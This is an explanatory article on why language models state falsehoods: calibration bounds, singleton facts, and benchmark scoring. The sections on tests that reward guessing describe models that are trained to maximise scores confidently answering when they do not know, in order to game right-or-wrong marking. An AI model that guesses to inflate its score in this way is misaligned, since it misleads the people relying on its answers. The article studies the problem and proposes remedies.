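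All three wrong answers are dates. A sentence that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" needs a date, whoever the person is, and the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained learned what kind of answer a sentence needs long before they learned any individual's details. If the name doesn't help the model choose, the model spreads its probability over many dates, any of which completes the sentence grammatically. Ordinary text also contains few admissions of ignorance, because people who don't know a birthday mostly write nothing about it. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a writer who starts a statement rarely breaks off to admit not knowing how it ends.

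Less fluent models were less likely to mislead people. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, mostly wrote gibberish that nobody was likely to mistake for fact.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala argue that a model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their argument depends on calibration, which means that the probabilities a model gives match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Training tends to make language models calibrated too, because when a model gives a group of statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities can lower its loss.

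"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor has to treat them as likely. But almost any such sentence that a model makes up will be false.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer gives that birthday. The next birthday somebody writes down therefore has about a 20% chance of being new to the model. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

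A calibrated model produces unfamiliar birthdays about as often as people do, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes are unfamiliar. It can't work out the right dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these unfamiliar birthdays are false.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 80 million mentions were about 5 million well-known people, four out of five people would appear only once, but the expected error rate would still be 20%.

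Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of statements that are the only mention of their fact, *W* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of statements in the training text, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In the birthday example, *s* is 0.2, *W* is 364 and *N* is 100 million, so the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − *δ*. A perfectly calibrated model, for which *δ* is 0, would get at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method would get at most about 20.1% wrong, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With only 1,000 statements, however, the third term is larger than 2, so the bound is negative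 and sets no minimum error rate.

They derive this from a more general comparison. Writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because any model can be used to recognise them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate in writing is then at least roughly twice its error rate when used this way on an equal mix of valid and invalid statements.

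A model can also make grammatical errors if it can't connect distant words. For example, a trigram model predicts the next word from only the last two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only "out of", so it can't tell whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind" and must get at least half of these completions wrong. A model that can connect distant words avoids the error by learning that the pronoun must match the subject. But no change to the network would let it work out a birthday that its training data never mentions, because no rule determines birthdays.

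### What the bound leaves out

The argument assumes that the training statements are all true and drawn independently, that falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, and that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Some of these assumptions favour the model. Real training text, for example, contains errors that models repeat. The last assumption can make the bound too pessimistic, since a model can often guess someone's country from their name.

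The bound would apply even to a model that remembered everything it had read, because the facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many facts never appear. A real model also forgets much of what it has read, and the small model that Pan and colleagues trained never learned about people mentioned fewer than 508 times. Error rates should therefore be well above the bound.

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because catalogues, authors' websites and other papers usually mention a published work several times. They find none for arithmetic errors either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Smith and colleagues found that models still invent references, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 over legal research that cited cases a model had made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

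Falsehoods are avoidable in a finished product, despite the title of the 2024 paper. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it isn't calibrated in their sense. The bound concerns models that have only learned to predict text, and developers train chatbots further. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before that training and less so afterwards.

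### Testing and extending the argument

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how many facts appeared only once. They first trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. These models choose each item using only the one before it, so they can give one film another film's year. As the share of training records that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which is why their error rate could stay below the share of records that appeared once.

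Miao and Kearns then trained T5 and GPT-2 models further on invented biographies and again found fewer falsehoods when fewer facts appeared only once. They also tried to make the models less calibrated by repeating some of the biographies. In a small T5 model, repeating 5% of them ten times in the last third of training cut the rate of false statements by about 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition cut the rate by 8–10%, but late repetition raised it.

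That improvement was measured in text the models wrote without being asked a question. When the researchers asked the T5 model for particular people's details, its error rate stayed about the same, while a model trained without the repetition slowly improved. The repetition probably led the model to write more about people whose details it already got right, which wouldn't help someone asking about anybody else.

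Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent falsehoods, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that aren't in its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that never innovates never states a falsehood, since everything it repeats is true. A model that does innovate almost certainly states some, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false because truths are so rare, and if it settles on one, it has no way to pick a true one.

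Suppose at most one in a thousand of the statements missing from the training text is true. By one of Das and Srivastava's bounds, there is at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the probability a model gives to new statements falls on false ones. This bound doesn't depend on the amount of training text. An earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala weakened as the text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem.

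The result applies to facts like birthdays, where the training text gives no clue. It doesn't apply to every new sentence, because real models constantly write true ones by rewording what they have learned or drawing conclusions from it. Das and Srivastava's main experiment doesn't test facts like birthdays. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and language models judge whether each new text could be a review, which a false text could be too. Models that innovated more failed this test more often.

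### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and none by declining, so it maximizes its score by always answering. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would make about 997 false statements and still score two or three points more than a model that admits it doesn't know.

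"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on such tests will get models that guess.

Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and to tell the model the value of *t* in the question. The expected score for answering becomes

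$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Declining always scores zero. The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows this score at four levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Lose 1 point (*t* = 50%) | Lose 3 points (*t* = 75%) | Lose 9 points (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
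| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.)

Any particular confidence threshold for answering is somewhat arbitrary, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that this matters less if the question states the threshold, because the same model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. The paper also rejects leaving the problem to specialised hallucination tests. A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know would do better on those tests but still score lower than a model that guesses on all the others, so the paper calls for mainstream tests to penalise wrong answers.

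A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Models often seem to have the information they need to decline. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected false statements from a model's probabilities or internal activity, and inconsistent answers are also a sign of guessing. But an instruction may not be enough by itself, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person after being told to answer only if it knew.

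Marking every answer as right, wrong or declined is also crude. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and useful answer about Kalai's birthday, but a test that requires the exact date would give it no credit.

Kalai and colleagues support their claim about incentives with a survey of tests. They don't report an experiment in which changing the marking made a model guess less, so other parts of chatbot training may matter more. Some tests have since changed. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, a widely used overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on one set of factual questions and 5% to avoiding false answers on the same set. Under those weights, a model that gets 40% of the questions right, gets 30% wrong and declines the rest would gain from attempting one more only if it had at least a 59% chance of being right. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the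 nine tests that gave no credit for declining, now has a multiple-choice version from Artificial Analysis with an option to decline.

### How often current models guess

The factual questions in that ranking come from AA-Omniscience, a test that the company Artificial Analysis runs. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident.

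The test also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly answered} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. The table shows what three models did with every hundred questions, calculated from their published scores.

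| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is close to Grok 4's, yet it gave less than a third as many wrong answers because it answered far more questions correctly. The comparison across years is approximate because version 1.1 of the benchmark, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy.

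In late 2026 the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' October article on Gemini 4 Carbon reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Astra was more accurate than every model except Claude Fable 5.2, but of these four models it was the most likely to give a false answer when it didn't have the right one.

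Very small models can have low rates too. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

Developers have also reduced guessing without giving up correct answers. In Artificial Analysis' figures from early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 56% and 55% of the questions right but scored 16 and 33 after penalties. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts the drop in the hallucination rate at 38 percentage points. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, again with no loss of accuracy. These figures show that a model can decline more often without losing the facts it already recalls,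 but they don't show that new marking was responsible, because Google and OpenAI may have changed many things between these models.

The rate counts every wrong answer as one the model should have withheld, but some wrong answers aren't guesses. A model that learned a false date from its training text may be as confident in that date as in a true one.

Hallucination rates from different tests can differ widely. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the 51% rate on AA-Omniscience, which uses difficult questions and leaves correct answers out of the calculation.

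### What changes when a model can search

A model with a search engine doesn't have to rely on its parameters. This should help most with rare facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, because the search has to find only one page that gives the fact.

A model that finds the right page must also be able to use it, and the 561-million-parameter models in *NanoKnow* mostly couldn't. Larger models use documents far better, though they can still add things the documents don't contain. Kalai and Vempala report that models sometimes do this when summarising a text, even when told to use only that text. The researchers see no statistical reason for these errors, because a developer can check the output against the source and filter out whatever isn't there. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's further training reduced such errors more than it reduced false statements made from memory.

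Search can also fail to find an answer, or find a page about someone else with the same name. Suppose a model can't answer 60 of 100 questions from memory, and search supplies the right page for 50 of them. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing on the other ten. Kalai and colleagues make this point about all models that search, and add that search won't fix a counting mistake. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably got 1.

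Some tests of document work now penalise fabrication heavily. In its version of Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis checks everything a model writes against the source documents. Work that contains one serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.
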